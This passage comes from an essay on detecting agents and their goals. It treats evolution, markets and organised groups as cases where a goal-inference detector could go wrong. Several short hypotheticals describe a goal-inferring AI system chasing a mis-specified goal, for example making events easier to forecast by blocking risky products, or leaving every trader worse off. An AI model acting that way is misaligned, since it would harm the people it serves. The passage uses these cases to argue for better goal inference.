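In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) apply regret to selection in general. They compare an evolving lineage with one whose mix of types stays fixed through the same sequence of environments, and prove that selection cannot gain more information than its regret. They also show that selection is an asymptotically optimal algorithm for the basic problem populations face. These results are impressive, but a fixed mix of types is a much easier benchmark to beat than a designer who can invent new ones.

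Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that evolution can use past experience to do better in the future, as a learner does, and that this might explain why its designs look so intelligent. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) starts from the observation that variation, selection and inheritance themselves evolve. For example, if an animal's development comes to link the lengths of its left and right legs, one mutation can lengthen both, and fewer mutations produce lopsided animals. The link stores information about which changes worked before. It will help only as long as the future resembles the past, which is also true of much human learning.

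In *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* (2022), Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues try to derive replication and natural selection from a general theory of learning. If all evolution is learning, finding that a process learns will not help a detector distinguish agents from non-agents.

### Performance in twelve flasks

Biologists have to reconstruct most of evolution's history, but they have watched some of it in an experiment Richard Lenski started in February 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks of glucose solution. Every day researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it doubles nearly seven times. They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later thaw an ancestor, grow it alongside its descendants and see which multiplies faster.

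Fitness rose in all 12 populations, fastest in the early years. According to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*, it was still rising after 50,000 generations and fitted a curve with no upper limit. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the team had frozen the samples from generation 82,500 by late November 2025. At generation 80,000, in August 2024, Barrick was "pretty sure" that the bacteria were fitter in their flasks than ever before.

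This experiment is about the best case for scoring selection as competent, because the goal is short, the environment hardly changes and twelve separate runs gave similar results. The bacteria also evolved some surprising traits. After about 31,000 generations, a lineage in one flask began to use citrate as food, which was in the solution to help the cells take up iron. Several populations evolved higher mutation rates, which gave them more chances of a useful mutation but also produced more harmful ones. This supports the point that variation itself evolves.

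Some changes spread without improving fitness themselves. At generation 80,000, one population produced a single red colony among about a hundred white ones on a test plate. Fewer than 800 generations later, all 54 colonies on the plate were red. Alexa Morton, who managed the daily work in Barrick's laboratory, reported that the colour came from a mutation with no effect on fitness in the flasks. It must have spread because the same cells also carried something useful. A detector that measured only colour would wrongly identify redness as a goal of the population.

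### Slow progress without foresight

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky (2007) calculates how slow selection is. If a new allele gives its carriers 3% more children than everyone else, the chance that it ever spreads through the population is about 2s, where s is the advantage, or about 6%. In the other 94% of cases, the first few carriers die or fail to reproduce for unrelated reasons, and the allele disappears.

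If the allele does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N) / s generations, where N is the population size. For 100,000 individuals and a 3% advantage, that is 2 × 11.513 / 0.03, or about 768 generations, which is more than 19,000 years at 25 years per human generation. In small populations, chance can outweigh selection. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel* gives a rule of thumb that this starts to happen when N times s falls to about 1, which for a 3% advantage means a population of about 33.

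The example also shows how a detector could overrate selection. Without any advantage, a new allele has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking over a population of 100,000, so a success counts as about 16.6 bits. Hledík and colleagues' formula also includes the failures, and gives only about 0.67 bits per new copy. A detector that looked only at the alleles organisms carry today would miss the 16 or so failures behind each success.

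Biologists also disagree about this count. The geneticist Motoo Kimura measured genetic information from changes in gene frequencies. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) argues that his method can assign more than one bit to the spread of an allele, and that this is impossible in modern information theory.

Selection also responds only to effects that have already happened. Suppose a notice in the office announces that the cleaners will use a stronger disinfectant from next month. The operator can read it and move a houseplant out of the way, but the bacteria cannot prepare. If resistance slows their growth, selection will go on removing the resistant cells until the disinfectant arrives.

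Foresight matters most when parts are useful only in combination. Yudkowsky imagines an allele B that gives a 5% advantage, but only to carriers of another allele, A. When 1% of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading through the population is 0.1%. A has to become common, which may take a thousand generations, before selection can strongly favor B. By planning ahead, a human programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

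*Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) asks which mechanisms can evolve in realistic populations and times. It treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning, in which mutations make small changes to a rule and the only feedback is how well the rule performs overall. If all combinations of conditions are equally common, rules such as "grow if it is warm and wet" can evolve, but rules such as "grow if an odd number of these 20 signals are present" cannot. A rule that ignores even one of the 20 signals is right half the time, the same as guessing, so a population one signal short of the right rule does no better than one far from it. Someone who could see individual examples labelled with the right answers could find the rule with ordinary algebra.

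### When selection lowers fitness

A type's fitness can depend on which other types are present. Suppose some bacteria release an enzyme that breaks down food for all their neighbours, while others save energy by not making the enzyme but still eat the food it breaks down. If p is the share of producers, let each producer leave 1 + p descendants and each non-producer 1.2 + p.

When 90% of the bacteria are producers, average fitness is 1.92. Freeloaders always do better than producers, so their share grows every generation until hardly any producers remain and average fitness has fallen to 1.2. Each generation follows the replicator equation exactly, but if chance alone decided which bacteria reproduced, average fitness would, on average, stay at 1.92. If the goal is high average fitness, selection does worse here than a random policy.

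Fruit of Preterition explains that a theorem by the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher covers only selection's own contribution to changes in average fitness in a constant environment, and leaves out effects like those of the freeloaders. Some readers wrongly take the theorem to mean that selection always raises average fitness.

A detector could instead treat the goal as a mix of types that resists invasion by others. Harper proves that if a population has such a mix, selection moves nearby populations steadily towards it. But this amounts to defining the goal as whatever evolution ends up doing, and a table would also score highly if its goal were defined that way.

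McGee and colleagues' limit on information gain still holds in such cases, because regret compares the population with a fixed mix of types in the same conditions. So selection can learn efficiently while making everyone worse off, which rules out the idea that it is pursuing average fitness.

### Organisms as agents

Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, notes that popular culture often treats evolution as an agent, "Mother Nature", who chooses the best traits and discards the worst. The book Veit is reviewing, *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) by the philosopher Samir Okasha, distinguishes two types of agential thinking. Type 1 treats an organism as an agent, as when a biologist says that a rabbit freezes in order to avoid being seen. The "Mother Nature" picture is type 2, which treats selection itself as an agent.

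According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha holds that type 1 thinking is appropriate only where there is "unity of purpose". A fox's teeth, legs and heart all help the fox to survive and reproduce, so it makes sense to treat the whole fox as having one goal. Organisms generally meet this condition, but genes and groups meet it less readily.

Selection does badly on the same test. Yudkowsky writes of "evolutions" in the plural because fox evolution works against rabbit evolution, and neither can copy a useful adaptation from the other. Selection may not have a single purpose even within one flask. In one of Lenski's populations, two lineages have lived side by side for tens of thousands of generations without either replacing the other.

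The biologist Alan Grafen defends the use of optimisation in evolutionary theory. His 1999 paper *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* uses the equations of population genetics to represent the mechanical process of evolution, and optimisation theory to represent the resulting appearance of design. A precise link between the two would justify biologists in predicting an animal's behaviour by asking what would maximise its fitness.

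However, Grafen's maximising agent is the individual, so the defence does not make selection an agent. Paternotte (2020) likewise distinguishes whether selection maximises something from whether it produces individuals that act as if they maximise something. The freeloading bacteria suggest that the answers can differ, because each freeloader behaves as an individual maximiser would, yet average fitness falls.

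### A different policy for evolution

A detector can score the operator by replacing the operator's policy with a different one and keeping everything else the same. It is harder to say what to replace in evolution. If the bacteria, the keyboard and the cleaning spray stay the same, the resistant bacteria will survive and the others will not. Selection is a consequence of those facts, so there is no separate policy to replace.

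Biologists get around this by choosing a comparison. Hledík and colleagues compare selection with neutral evolution. Kimura and the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane compared an evolving lineage with one that is already adapted. McGee and colleagues quote Joseph Felsenstein's remark that selection is costly only because it "is less efficient than divine intervention", and make their own comparison with a fixed mix of types. Each comparison is well defined within a model, but they lead to different conclusions, since selection looks very effective compared with chance but wasteful compared with a lineage that is already adapted.

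Hledík and colleagues compare selection to the controls an engineer chooses to steer a machine, but add that natural selection usually just follows from the circumstances and need not be optimal for anything. In a laboratory, an experimenter could replace it with a different policy, such as counting the cells of each type every evening and restoring the previous day's proportions, or breeding from the slowest growers. "A different policy" therefore has a reasonably clear meaning for one of Lenski's flasks, but it has no agreed meaning for the whole history of life, so the competence score that depends on it has none either.

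Evolution as a whole is therefore a false positive. Kenton and colleagues' test for adaptation would not exclude it, because gene frequencies would change if the genes had different effects. A detector also could not exclude it for arriving too late, because evolution produced the people who build AI systems. A better reason to exclude it is that no single goal predicts what it does. A single population in a constant environment is a borderline case, like a thermostat. Assuming that Lenski's bacteria are trying to grow faster in their flasks has predicted their evolution well for decades.

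If the new system chose evolution as its operator anyway, it would have to decide which organisms' descendants to count. It could encourage the human operator to have children, but it could produce descendants much faster by warming the room and feeding the bacteria on the keyboard.

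## Markets

Unlike natural selection, a market can respond to news about the future. If traders learn that a tin mine will close next year, they buy tin now and the price rises. People who have never heard of the mine then start using less tin.

*The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), uses the example of tin to explain why a market looks like the work of one mind. Tin may become scarce because someone has found a new use for it or because a source has dried up, and its users don't need to know which. They use less because the price has risen. Makers of substitutes then adjust, as do makers of substitutes for those substitutes. Nobody surveys the whole process, yet the result is one that a single mind might have reached if it had all the information scattered among these people. Hayek thought no planning board could collect that information, because much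 of it concerns circumstances known only to people on the spot.

A market is also hard to beat. Anyone who could reliably spot underpriced shares would buy them, and the buying would raise the price until the opportunity disappeared.

A detector could treat orders to buy and sell as a market's inputs, and prices and completed trades as its outputs. An alternative policy is easier to specify for a market than for evolution, since an official could set prices at random. But a market appears to have two skills, predicting events through its prices and allocating goods through its trades, and a detector might infer a different goal from each.

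### How prices come to predict

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. If a contract costs 70 cents, the market's forecast is 70%.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, assume that traders follow the Kelly rule, a betting strategy that makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. A trader who believes the probability is p, when the price is m, stakes this fraction of their wealth on the event:

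(p − m) / (1 − m)

If p is below m, the trader bets against the event and stakes (m − p) / m. The bets on the two sides balance at only one price, the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs.

Suppose the operator and the colleague have $50 each and bet on whether their company will win a contract. The operator thinks the chance is 90% and the colleague thinks it is 50%, so the price is 0.70.

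| | Belief | Stake | Wealth if the company wins | Wealth if it loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | 90% | $33.33 on a win | $64.29 | $16.67 |
| Colleague | 50% | $14.29 on a loss | $35.71 | $83.33 |

If the company wins, the operator's share of the money rises from 0.50 to about 0.64 and the colleague's falls to about 0.36. The price for a similar contract would then be 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 0.76. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. Someone who first thought the operator and the colleague were equally likely to have the right odds would now give the operator a 64% chance of having them. Natural selection changes the shares of types in a population in the same way.

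Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors with random, fixed beliefs about the probability of an event. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, wealth was concentrated among bettors who believed the probability was about two-thirds. The price had followed the evidence even though no bettor had learned anything.

They also prove a limit on how badly such a market can do. After each event, a forecaster's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If L is the market's total loss, Lᵢ is trader i's total loss, and wᵢ is the share of wealth that trader i started with, then for every trader:

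L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

Trader i's final share of the wealth is wᵢ multiplied by e^(L − Lᵢ), where wᵢ is the trader's starting share, L is the market's total loss and Lᵢ is the trader's total loss. Since no share can exceed 1, L can exceed Lᵢ by at most ln(1/wᵢ). With two traders who start equally rich, the market's total loss can exceed the better trader's by at most 0.69, however many events they bet on. With a thousand, the limit is 6.9. These limits hold even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

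This guarantee is strong, but it only compares the market with its own traders. If all of them know little, the price will be a poor forecast. The proof also assumes that no money enters or leaves the market, and real bettors often stake less than the Kelly rule recommends. In a simulation where they staked a fifth of the recommended amount, recent events moved the price too much and it never settled.

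### How accurate markets are

Real prediction markets have a good record, though a less consistent one than their supporters sometimes suggest. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) studied trading records from the US exchange Kalshi for the month before the 2024 presidential election. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. In the national race, the markets without tight limits on stakes scored 0.166 to 0.185, and the leading poll-based models scored 0.241 to 0.252.

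Those scores mean roughly that the markets gave Donald Trump a 57% to 59% chance while the models stayed near 50%, a modest lead on a single event. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but one national polling error could explain several of those wins. In 24 House races where few people traded, a poll-based model beat the market.

The study's evidence about who set the prices is more informative. Kalshi's traders were 86% male and half were under 30, and one-time traders put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and which way they bet was unrelated to the politics of the areas where they lived. As in the Kelly model, the price depended much more on the people who staked the most than on the average participant.

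Prediction markets had a mixed record in the 2026 elections. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the US midterm campaign but beat them near election day, when the polls were out of date. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reports that they predicted the overall result correctly. Earlier in the year, election results in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin had gone against market forecasts, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026).

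AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, but market prices are harder to beat. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that equalled superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the ForecastBench test. The system did worse than the market consensus on questions from heavily traded markets. Combining its forecasts with the consensus beat the consensus alone, so its forecasts contained information that the prices did not reflect.

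In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions for the first time. The institute considered the results more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute had listed the same caveat.

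In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined whether any forecaster had beaten the prices that ForecastBench showed to participants. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 68.1 when they saw the price, but would have scored 70.9 by copying it. Some of the prices came from sites that use play money or pool people's forecasts, so the result is partly about crowds in general.

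An operator with no special knowledge would therefore almost certainly forecast less accurately than a busy market. If the market's favourite won 800 of 1,000 evenly balanced yes-or-no events, someone guessing by coin flip would have about a 1 in 2^280 chance of doing as well. That gives the market about 280 bits before the penalty for describing the goal, compared with 20 for the assistant's empty inbox.

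As with evolution, the ADAM score would depend on where the boundary is drawn. The rule "average the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, and settle the bets" scores very low on its own. If the boundary also includes the traders, the score mostly measures their competence.

### What trade maximises

Economists call a set of prices a competitive equilibrium if everyone buys what they like best within their budget, firms maximise profit, and supply meets demand. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that, under standard assumptions, the resulting allocation maximises a weighted sum of the consumers' utilities:

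α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Each weight α is inversely proportional to that person's marginal utility of income, which is how much better off one more dollar would make them.

Suppose the office canteen has 14 cups of coffee and 26 cups of tea to sell each week. The operator has $10 and spends 80% of it on coffee, while the colleague has $30 and spends 80% of it on tea. At $1 a cup, everything sells. The operator gets 8 coffees and 2 teas, and the colleague gets 6 coffees and 24 teas.

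To check this against Negishi's theorem, suppose the operator's utility is 0.8 ln(coffee) + 0.2 ln(tea) and the colleague's is 0.2 ln(coffee) + 0.8 ln(tea). The colleague has three times as much to spend, so an extra dollar adds a third as much to the colleague's utility, and the weights on the operator's and colleague's utilities are in the ratio 10 to 30. A planner who maximised the weighted sum of their utilities would hand out the same cups as the market. With equal weights, the planner would give the operator 11.2 coffees and 5.2 teas.

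*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) describes the weights the market gives people as "one dollar one vote", in contrast to "one person one vote". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that the people who need goods least therefore get the most weight.

For some markets, a detector could specify this goal. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) discuss a class of utility functions for which equilibrium maximises a weighted geometric mean of everyone's utilities. The utility functions in the canteen example belong to this class, and the canteen behaves as though it had a goal while the two budgets stay fixed.

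Negishi's theorem alone is weak evidence that a market is an agent. Under the theorem's assumptions, any allocation that leaves no way to help one person without harming another maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities for some choice of weights. A detector can therefore infer from the theorem only that the market's allocation is efficient in this sense, and the weights only reflect who was rich to begin with.

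### Why a market has no stable goal

Now suppose the canteen will sell any number of cups at $1 each, and $10 passes from the colleague to the operator. Each now has $20, and together they buy 20 coffees and 20 teas instead of 14 coffees and 26 teas. Both combinations cost $40, so they could have afforded either one both times. Neither person's tastes changed, but a single customer with consistent tastes would not switch like this.

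In a whole economy, a change in prices can shift wealth in this way without anyone giving money away. When coffee becomes more expensive, coffee growers get richer and their tastes count for more. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s how little of the consistency of individuals survives this. They studied excess demand, the amount of each good that people want beyond what they already own. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that only three properties carry over from each person to the total:

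- Demand changes smoothly, without jumps, as prices change.
- The total value of excess demand is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.
- Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu proved that for any pattern of demand with these properties, some group of ordinary consumers would produce it, at least as long as no price gets too close to zero. The group's total demand may therefore imply a preference for one bundle over another at some prices and the opposite preference at others. It would be a mistake to build a detector that assumes a market has a utility function because every trader has one.

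Economists often model an economy as one "representative agent" whose choices match the combined choices of everyone in it. Kirman argued that this model "deserves a decent burial". The model is valid if, for example, everyone divides their spending in the same proportions at every income, but few economists find such conditions plausible. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, also find the requirements very restrictive.

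Even when a representative agent reproduces a market's choices, its preferences may not be anyone's. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison with two consumers and two situations. The representative agent makes exactly the choices that the two consumers make in total, but it prefers the first situation, while both consumers prefer the second. An AI system that correctly inferred the market's goal from its purchases, and then pursued that goal more capably, could make every trader worse off.

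### Can a market avoid exploitation without a goal?

There is a general argument that anything as hard to exploit as a market must have a utility function. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. A trader could charge them a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle forever. According to several theorems, a system that can't be exploited this way must be maximising something. The alignment researcher John Wentworth recalls on the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* that this argument led him to look for the utility function of the financial markets, and that he discovered economists thought there wasn't one.

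According to *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019), the argument doesn't apply to markets because a market resembles a committee that acts only by unanimous vote. Such a committee can't be led in circles, because no member will agree to a step that makes them worse off. But it may refuse to swap mushroom pizza for pepperoni or pepperoni for mushroom, so it keeps whichever it already has. A market's preferences depend on a hidden variable, the distribution of wealth among its traders, and the traders won't agree simply to give their wealth to each other.

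The hidden variable affects prices too. Suppose the operator and the colleague own 20 coffees and 20 teas between them. A coffee trades for about half a tea if the operator has a quarter of the wealth, and for almost two teas if the operator has three-quarters.

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, replied that he expects intelligent traders to combine deals and compensate each other, and so to act together like a single agent. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, someone offers a market two deals. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Each deal harms somebody, so a market that requires everyone's consent refuses both. But if Alice and Bob accept both deals and Alice then gives Bob a pepper, each ends up with one more pepper than they started with.

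Wentworth came to accept this view. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell imagine sharing a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is Wentworth's last choice and Lorell's first. Wentworth therefore vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If nobody offers a direct swap from mushroom to pepperoni, they can be stuck with mushroom.

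They could do better by signing a contract before the offers arrive. Each gives up a veto with some probability, and they choose the two probabilities so that anchovy is as likely as before. The only effect is to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell argue that traders will keep signing such contracts until their combined preferences form one utility function. They add that if real markets have no representative agent, someone should be able to get rich by arranging the missing contracts.

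The argument is convincing for two people who know each other and expect the same offers. It is much less convincing for a stock market, where millions of strangers would have to agree on terms covering everything that might happen. Wentworth and Lorell don't claim a rigorous proof, and they acknowledge that traders with different beliefs may find no contract that suits them all. Soares also accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding exploitation. So the reply gives a good reason to expect groups of very capable agents to acquire a common goal, but it doesn't show that today's markets have one.

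Differences in belief cause a further problem, because the bets that improve the market's predictions also change how it allocates goods. When the company wins its contract, the operator's share of the wealth rises from 50% to 64%. This makes later prices more accurate, but it also gives the operator's taste for coffee more weight in the canteen. The weights in Negishi's sum will keep changing as long as traders can bet on their disagreements.

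### The goal a detector would return

A detector given only market prices would probably identify the market's goal as "forecast events accurately". This goal is short to describe, and the market is very good at achieving it. But accurate forecasts are a by-product of traders' attempts to make money, and few traders care about them for their own sake. A system that adopted this goal could achieve it by making events easier to forecast, for example by preventing a company from ever trying a risky new product.

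A detector that used data on who gets what would return roughly an average of human goals weighted by wealth. The weights equal people's wealth only for certain utility functions, such as those in the canteen, but richer people generally get more weight. Firms and trading programs mostly add to the weight of whoever owns them. The average leaves out people with no money and anything nobody can buy or sell, so it would include the operator's wish for a safe trip home only to the extent that the operator could pay for one. The average would be accurate only until the distribution of wealth changed.

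The market as a whole is a false positive because it has no lasting goal of its own. Real people would still benefit if the system chose it, unlike if it chose the desk. An operator with a ten-thousandth of the wealth would get about a ten-thousandth of the weight. If the company's largest shareholder wanted the new system for the same afternoon as the operator, the system would work for the shareholder.

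## Corporations, states and other organised groups

A company, unlike a market, has a procedure for deciding what to do. Its board can vote to open an office in Lisbon and tell the staff to find a building. If the board reverses the vote, the staff stop looking.

A detector could treat the orders, payments and letters a company receives as its inputs, and the contracts it signs and the prices it charges as its outputs. Profit is the obvious candidate for its goal and is easy to describe briefly. Choosing a random policy for comparison is harder. If the random policy only writes the board's resolutions, competent staff still carry them out, and the company may do fairly well by luck. If it also chooses every word employees type, it will almost never produce a readable invoice, and the real company's score will be very high.

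### The case for group agents

The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that the statement "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" can be literally true, and not just a loose way of talking about the company's managers. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. If scientists can't explain something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, List argues, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one, the same kind of reason physicists have for believing in electromagnetic fields.

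The argument doesn't apply to every collection of people. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent explains nothing about them. Workers on strike act together, but List holds that the agents are still the individual workers. A group agent needs representations of how things are and how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. In a company, these might be its sales forecasts, its targets and its staff. The company can still be an agent even if its members disagree bitterly about the targets.

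List's reason for treating firms as agents is provisional, because a better theory might explain firms entirely through the people in them. Until someone has such a theory, a detector that relies on predictive success should classify firms as agents, as economists do. A firm would also pass Kenton and colleagues' test for adaptation.

States are a less clear case. Political scientists often model the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as two players in a game, and this works well for decisions about missiles. But a government that loses an election may hand over to one with opposite aims. A detector that assumed a single goal would then have the same trouble it had with the triangle that changed course between balloons. It might do better if it assumed a goal that all governments share, such as keeping control of the state's territory.

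A group agent doesn't need human members. When a honeybee swarm looks for a new home, scouts inspect different cavities and return to dance, longer for better ones. The dances recruit more scouts, and once enough of them have gathered at one cavity, the whole swarm flies there. The swarm can choose the best of several sites even if no bee has compared them. An ant colony or a swarm is probably a real agent, though nobody would want it as an operator. It might be easier for a detector to score than a company, because its workers rarely reproduce and so have few interests that conflict with the colony's. Its goal of survival and reproduction has a short description, and it achieves far more than one insect could.

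### The discursive dilemma

A group's views may differ from those of most of its members. Suppose the company's three directors are deciding whether to buy an AI system. They agree that the company should buy it if and only if it is both safe and affordable.

| | The system is safe | The company can afford it | The company should buy it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
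| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most directors think the system is safe and most think the company can afford it, but most also think the company shouldn't buy it. These majority views are inconsistent, even though each director's own views are consistent.

To act coherently, the board has to overrule a majority of its directors on at least one question. It could vote on safety and cost separately and buy the system because both votes passed, even though two of the three directors oppose the purchase. Or it could vote only on the purchase and reject it. It would then officially have to hold that the system is unsafe or too expensive, although a majority rejects each of those claims.

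A cleverer voting rule won't help. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions for problems of this kind:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual views.
- It counts all members equally.
- It decides every proposition in the same way, using only the members' views on that proposition.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views.

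The three directors show why. If a rule counts people equally and treats all propositions alike, only the number of directors who accept a claim can matter. If two directors are enough for the board to accept a claim, the board accepts that the system is safe, that it is affordable and that the company shouldn't buy it, which is a contradiction. If two are not enough, the board doesn't accept that the system is safe. To have a complete set of views, it must then accept that the system is unsafe, which only Chloe believes, so one director must be enough. But only Ana thinks the company should buy the system, so the board must also accept that it should buy a system it considers unsafe.

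Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) describes a case devised by Philip Pettit in which three employees must decide whether to give up some pay for a safety measure. Each will vote for it only if they believe the danger is serious, the measure works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these claims, so every claim has a two-to-one majority, but all three oppose the sacrifice. If the group votes on the claims and follows the results, it will make a sacrifice that none of its members supports.

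This is why a group's goal can differ from any weighted sum of its members' goals. Every employee prefers to keep the money, so any weighted sum of their preferences also favours keeping it, provided no weight is negative and at least one is positive. The group gives the money up anyway, so it can't be maximising any such sum. By contrast, a market does maximise a weighted sum of what its traders want under Negishi's assumptions.

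The employees differ in what they want as well as in what they believe. How serious the danger is is a question of belief, but whether a pay cut is bearable depends mostly on what a person wants. Even if the employees all wanted the same thing, and would all vote for the sacrifice if they adopted the group's beliefs, the group would still be acting on a combination of beliefs that no member holds. ADAM, which infers beliefs along with goals, would have to attribute that combination to the group.

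The procedure also gives members a reason to vote tactically. An employee who accepts that the danger is serious but opposes the sacrifice can block it by voting that the danger is minor. The group's official beliefs may then reflect its members' tactics more than their opinions.

Companies have goals that aren't simply the sum of what their members want. For example, a company may be trying to sell more printers even if none of its employees has that as a personal goal. Founding documents, bonus schemes and company law push a company towards particular aims, which can persist even after every employee has been replaced.

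### How well groups perform

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor of intelligence. In 2010, Anita Woolley and four colleagues reported a similar factor for groups. In two studies, they gave 40 groups of three people a set of five tasks, and 152 groups of two to five people a set of ten. A single factor accounted for 43.4% of the variation in performance in one study and 44.1% in the other.

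The factor also predicted how well groups did on a further task in each of two studies, with correlations of 0.52 for computer checkers and 0.28 for an architectural design problem, according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*. The average intelligence of a group's members predicted these results less well, with a correlation of 0.18 in both studies, which suggested that a group could have a kind of intelligence its members lacked.

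Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and found only weak support for the collective intelligence factor, which explained little of the variation in performance on many tasks. They also argued that some of the correlation between tasks might be an artefact. For example, groups that hardly try will do badly at everything, which makes their scores look related.

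Two large reviews reached different conclusions. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. The best predictor of this factor was how well members worked together, ahead of their individual skill. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples with 1,359 groups and found that Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every attempt by independent researchers had partly or completely failed.

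Woolley also co-wrote the review that supported the factor, so independent replications should carry extra weight. Rowe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on other tasks. In the samples that also measured members' average intelligence, that average had a correlation of only 0.06 with performance. But they note that earlier reviews of group performance had put this second correlation at 0.28, which would make the new measure no better than an ordinary intelligence test. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) has since divided the general factor into collective memory, attention and reasoning.

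These studies are only indirect evidence about companies. The groups had two to six members and typically worked together for an hour or two. The studies also compared groups with other groups, so they don't show whether a group can outperform its best member.

Chess offers a more direct comparison between a group and an individual. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, played a game against "the World", a team that chose each move by online vote. More than 50,000 people took part over the whole game. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

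Most of the team contributed very little. Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that the number of voters soon rose to about 5,000, and that 90% to 95% of them saw only the moves recommended by four young coaches. A core of 10 to 20 people became the team's regular unofficial analysts on a bulletin board. One coach, 15-year-old Irina Krush, passed ideas from the bulletin board on to the voters.

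The voting system had serious flaws. One member tested its security and single-handedly supplied 5% of the vote for a move that sacrificed the queen. On move 58, an email problem delayed Krush's recommendation, and the voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly.

But the team had already lost its chance of a draw four moves earlier. Another coach, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a queen move that later analysis suggests would have saved the game. The team failed to recognise the better move and followed Krush, advancing a pawn instead.

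The former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of about 70,000 players in 2024, as Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. But in 2025, a team of 143,000 held Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, to a draw. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the team had five coaches and cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 per move. On the fifth move, 35% of voters chose a blunder that would have lost a piece, and it fell 700 votes short of being chosen.

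### Are corporations superhuman?

Companies are much better organised than an online crowd, and some writers consider them superhuman already. In his 2017 talk *Dude you broke the Future*, the science fiction writer Charles Stross called them "slow AIs". Boing Boing (2017) describes them as machines that people designed to pursue one kind of growth above every moral consideration, and adds that the writer Ted Chiang takes a similar view. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* sets out in more detail the argument that corporations are already a kind of misaligned superintelligence, because they outperform individuals at many cognitive tasks and pursue profit, which differs from what humanity wants.

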